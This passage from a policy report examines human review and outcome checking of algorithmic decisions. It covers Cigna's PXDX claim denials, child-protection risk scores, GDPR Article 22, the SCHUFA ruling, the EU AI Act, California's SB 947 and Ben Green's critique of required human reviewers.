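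Some doctors object to the whole approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, but that reason applies only to the first phase. The American consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

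The objection is right about case review, since a 10% sample leaves nine in ten prescriptions unreviewed by a doctor. It is less persuasive about checking as a whole, provided someone keeps tracking what happens to patients. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, raises the more practical problem that a vendor may be able to change a system substantially once it is in use without facing the same scrutiny again. Evidence about the old version is then of little use for estimating p for the new one, so the system should return to an earlier stage after a major change.

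### Reviews of 1.2 seconds

An organisation under pressure to cut costs may keep a human reviewer but stop requiring them to check the algorithm's output. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. PXDX checks whether a test or treatment appears on a list that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If not, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a company doctor.

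Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a different decision, whether to approve expensive care in advance, according to an article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that this was too short to do the job well. Reviewing the 300,000 claims at four minutes each would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of about 60 full-time doctors over the two months.

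Cigna had a financial reason to avoid human checking. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the claims were for about that much, so paying them was cheaper until PXDX lowered the cost of denial. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim.

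Cigna had reduced c in the review rule almost to zero, but h was also close to zero, because a doctor who does not open the file has almost no chance of fixing a wrong denial. The company also bore little of the loss. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If every appeal succeeded, a wrongly denied bill of $350 would cost the insurer $17.50 on average, and patients would pay the rest. An organisation that counts only its own losses will buy much less review than the people affected by its decisions would want.

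Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was among those who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews happen after treatment, nobody goes without care. ProPublica could not say what share of the denials were wrong. Because PXDX is a matching list that predicts nothing about a patient, the case is evidence about hurried review, not about errors in prediction.

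According to HealthLeaders, two Cigna members sued the company in California over PXDX. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another insurer, is a separate case about a different algorithm. The two cases are easy to confuse, partly because the former executive behind PXDX told ProPublica that his group had earlier built a similar bulk-denial system at UnitedHealthcare.

### What outcome checking has to save

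The cost of outcome checking depends less on the number of cases than the cost of review does, so the review rule does not apply to it. An analyst needs much the same software and skills to compare 1,000 predictions with their outcomes as to compare 100,000. An audit is worthwhile if it leads the organisation to correct a fault early enough to save more than the audit costs.

In the earlier example of conversations with patients near the end of life, a drifting model lost $37,500 for every 100 flags. A $30,000 audit would pay for itself if it led the hospital to stop the programme 80 flags sooner. A hospital that flags 1,000 patients a year would make 80 flags in about a month, but a clinic that flags 20 a year would take four years. Small organisations may therefore need to share the cost of audits, or use a simpler procedure that needs less checking.

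### Costs and benefits in child protection

In the Colorado trial, children had fewer injury admissions when teams could see a risk score. *Better Together?* reports that the trial's cost-benefit analysis "suggests clear policy implications for scaling". The benefits did not require more investigations or other services.

That analysis covers the value of adding an algorithm to human decisions, not the value of keeping people in the process. The county was already paying the staff who did this work. Three or four teams met every weekday morning to discuss new reports. If a team of five spent ten minutes on each of the 2,832 reports in the trial, the discussions took about 2,360 hours of staff time.

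To decide whether those hours are worth paying for, the county would have to compare teams using the score with the score alone. The researchers could only estimate the difference, but they concluded that teams with the score would probably do better at preventing harm and treating groups equally. Automating the decision would not save all the hours, because the teams also plan what to do next for each family. A score may shorten the discussions, though. *Better Together?* cites an evaluation at another agency, where teams spent slightly less time on each discussion when they had a similar tool.

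## What do laws require, and does a required human reviewer protect people?

An organisation that thinks case review costs too much may have to provide it anyway, because laws in the EU, California and elsewhere require it. These laws cover outcome checking much less.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated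 decisions must include its own safeguards.

An organisation can therefore comply by having a person make each decision or, where automation is allowed, by offering human review to anyone who asks. Article 22 does not require anyone to compare past decisions with what later happened.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's privacy regulators advised in 2018 that, for the article not to apply, human involvement must be more than token and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, a bank could avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal.

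### Scores that someone else relies on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasons. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's last step counted as a decision, people would lose protection, because Article 22 of the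 GDPR would not cover SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated the score, and the bank might not know how it was calculated.

A bank employee's signature is therefore not enough to take a score outside Article 22. But the court did not say how often a bank must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. A lender that refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants very probably draws strongly on scores, but a refusal rate of 60% might not be enough.

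The ruling also concerns how much an organisation depends on a score, not whether the score is accurate. A bank could reduce its dependence by overriding scores at random, which would make its lending decisions worse.

### Has Article 22 been amended?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the article had not changed by early December 2026. The new wording would have listed the circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

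A draft that circulated among the member states early in 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the member states agreed on a negotiating position for the whole package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Final talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament should have one in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

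### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include software for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants, deciding who qualifies for public benefits and estimating the risk that someone will offend.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

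These articles require that people be able to step in, but generally not that a person review every case. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, such as from a street camera. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 72 comes closest of these rules to requiring outcome checking. It requires developers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. But it does not specify how many predictions to compare with outcomes, or how much error is too much.

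The developer may also lack the necessary data. A lender knows which customers repaid, but the company that sold it the software does not. Article 72 will therefore work only if users pass on what they learn. The Act requires them to monitor a system and inform the developer where relevant.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved changes intended to simplify the law while keeping its main provisions. The member states then gave their final approval, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new starting dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own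 EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### California's SB 947

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which limits how employers use software to discipline or dismiss workers. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. The governor had vetoed an earlier attempt in 2025, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

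The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a person corroborated the result. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

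The reviewer may use other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses, but the law also appears to allow a review that uses only the data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner breaks, and software flags the worker for long periods of inactivity. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same periods and could conclude that the output is right, while one who asks the supervisor will learn about the broken scanner.

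The original bill was stricter than the final law. Senator Jerry McNerney's office said in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* that the bill would require "independent verification" and ban systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. The final law does not require the reviewer to be independent. Its ban on prediction covers only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights, and taking action against them for it.

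Enforcement may also be weak. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review costs $60 in staff time, then under this penalty alone an employer would expect to save money by skipping reviews if its chance of being caught was below 12%. Courts can also order employers to pay punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier.

SB 947 does not require employers to check outcomes. Checking them would be difficult for dismissals, because an employer cannot observe how well a dismissed worker would have performed.

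| Rule | Case review | Outcome checking |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person makes the decision or, in some permitted cases, reviews it on request | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee and override the system, but need not review each case | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Not required | Developers must track performance in use, by methods they largely choose |
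| SB 947 | Required if the employer relies mainly on software | Not required |

### Green's case against required reviewers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the most thorough case against relying on such rules. Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk tools used in criminal justice and in Allegheny County. Green uses "human oversight" to mean what this report calls case review.

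Twenty of the 41 documents restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 does. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first objects that people cannot do the job these policies give them. The rules on solely automated decisions fail most obviously, because they do not apply in most courts and child welfare agencies, where a person already makes the final decision. Where the rules do apply, an agency can avoid them by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The right to ask for a human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and even they may be harmed before they get an answer.

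Green argues that giving officials discretion does not solve the problem either, because they often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and some have been harsher towards Black defendants than White defendants with the same score.

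None of the policies that call for "meaningful" review defines it, but Green finds three common elements: reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Most judges can already disagree with an algorithm. Explaining how an algorithm works can make people trust its wrong advice more, and people tend to give extra weight to whatever it emphasises, often without realising it.

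How often a reviewer agrees with an algorithm is a poor test of whether they are really reviewing it, though some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and a reviewer corrects all five errors, the reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who missed all five errors and overrode five correct decisions would have the same agreement rate, but ten people would be left with wrong decisions.

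Green's second objection is that a required reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so the agency can keep using it without improving it. If officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, or if it leaves out something essential to the decision, he argues, they should improve it or stop using it.

### Wisconsin v. Loomis

Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the report violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

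The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It also required COMPAS reports to include written warnings about the tool's weaknesses, including that risk tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. The court thus recognised that outcomes need checking, but it addressed the warning to judges, who cannot do that checking from a single defendant's file.

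Green objects that the warnings leave judges with contradictory advice. The court praised risk tools for giving judges reliable information, then told judges that the information might be wrong or biased. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate risk for some groups still does not know whether it has overestimated a particular defendant's risk.

Green also objects to the court's reason for upholding the sentence, which was that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He argues that if a score may only support decisions that judges would have made anyway, there is no reason to use it, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

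Green is right that judges' discretion did not answer the court's doubts about whether COMPAS was accurate enough to use. If a judge's other reasons justified any sentence from four to six years, a score could help the judge choose within that range without determining the sentence alone. Some defendants would still spend longer in prison because of the score, which is what Loomis objected to. Judges also may not know how much a score has influenced them, so their assurance that it made no difference is weak evidence.

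### Who gets the blame?

Green argues that required reviewers also protect the people who choose and sell algorithms. An agency can praise its software for being more objective than its staff, then blame the staff when the software makes a mistake. Austria's employment service promoted the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics complained, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion".

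When an algorithm makes a mistake, the people using it can take the blame. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. All three companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green places more of the responsibility on the police leaders and vendors who introduced the software.

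Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, and freeing reviewers from all responsibility would give them less reason to check. But a tool with that error rate would not have been a sound basis for arrests however careful the officers were. Facial recognition identifies people rather than predicting what they will do, so an officer can often discover a wrong match by checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime. A caseworker has no such test for a forecast, so blaming a reviewer for a wrong forecast is harder to justify.

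The laws described above do not formally shift blame to reviewers. GDPR duties fall on the organisation that decides how to use the data. Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A legally responsible organisation can still discipline its staff, however. SB 947 protects employees who help to enforce it, but does not specify whether that includes a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a dismissal.

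### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. He does not conclude that governments should ban all algorithms or let them decide alone.

The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software was; Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision requires individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task it will perform.

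| | Little need for individual judgment | Great need for individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the report must also include evidence that the proposed review works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, because this is quick and harms nobody, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency could do this by planting known faults in old case files, as described in an earlier section. It would also need a plan to monitor how staff use the tool after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

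The agency would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Green bases this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to describe any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval.

Like Wang and colleagues, Green puts the burden of proof on the organisation, but he would also require it to test the reviewers. None of the policies he surveyed required such testing before launch. Article 22 and SB 947 don't require it either, so an employer can comply with SB 947 without knowing whether its reviewers have ever recognised a wrong output.

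### How well has the critique held up?

Field trials published since 2022 have had more mixed results than Green's survey reported. Child protection staff in Colorado and Northampton County appeared to get better results when they could see a score and decide against it. In Dane County, giving a judge the score made no significant difference.

The Colorado trial counts against one of Green's rules. The tool's score left out the current allegation, which is essential to deciding whether to investigate, so Green would have the county add that information or stop using the tool. Yet children seem to have fared better when staff had the incomplete score and considered the allegation themselves.

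But these trials tested the effect of giving a score to people who were already making the decisions, so they do not show that a required reviewer protects people from an algorithm. To test that, a trial would need to compare an algorithm that decides alone with one that a person supervises. Researchers have so far only estimated that comparison in courts and child protection, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm would have. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad, but he is right to demand evidence in each setting.

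Under his proposal, laboratory tests may rule out useful tools, because the participants often lack the extra information that staff such as the Colorado teams have. Public approval should therefore allow for a randomised trial in real use that ends on a set date unless the results are good.

The proposal also sets a lower standard for human decisions than for algorithms. In most of Green's table, people decide alone unless research supports using the algorithm, but nobody has to show that those decisions are accurate or fair. If caseworkers currently miss many children in danger, delaying a better system for two years while an agency gathers evidence also does harm.

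Finally, approval before launch cannot protect people against drift. The Veterans Health Administration's risk score was stable until the pandemic, so a council would have had good reason to approve it in 2016. Green asks for monitoring after launch, but mainly of how staff respond to the algorithm. An agency would also need to compare predictions with outcomes, and the council would need the power to withdraw its approval.

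### Reasons to require a reviewer even if accuracy stays the same

People also have reasons other than accuracy to want a person involved. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that justice requires a person to consider the circumstances of each case, at least where the decision involves a moral judgment. On this view, a defendant is entitled to a judge who listens, even if a formula would predict equally well.

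A reviewer who never meets or hears from the person concerned does little to give them a hearing. The Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim gave patients no more of a hearing than software would have. They may have made things worse by giving the impression that a doctor had considered the claim.

The reviewer is more useful when people can contest a decision. In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, an official who had to answer the parents' objections might have found mistakes that rereading the records would not have revealed.

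By this standard, Article 22 offers more than SB 947 in the cases it covers, because it gives people a right to state their view and contest the decision. SB 947 gives a dismissed worker a notice, a contact person and, on request, a description of the data, but no right to a second decision. Under both, the person affected has to act first. An organisation could reduce that burden by sending people the main facts behind a decision and inviting corrections before the decision takes effect.

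### The people around the reviewer

A reviewer's usefulness also depends on coworkers. The division of hospital oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe works only if the radiologist who overrides the software reports its errors, the safety officer takes the reports seriously, and the hospital committee is willing to act on them.

In Allegheny County, screeners gave less weight to the incorrect scores before anyone had identified the fault. If they had recorded why they disagreed with a score and an analyst had read those reasons together, the county might have found the false zeros sooner.

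Under the AI Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must inform its developer and stop using it. SB 947 has no similar requirement. A reviewer who finds an output misleading must keep the employer from using it against that worker, but need not tell the vendor or look for other workers with the same problem. If a warehouse's scanners all have the same defect, each worker's protection depends on a different reviewer noticing it.
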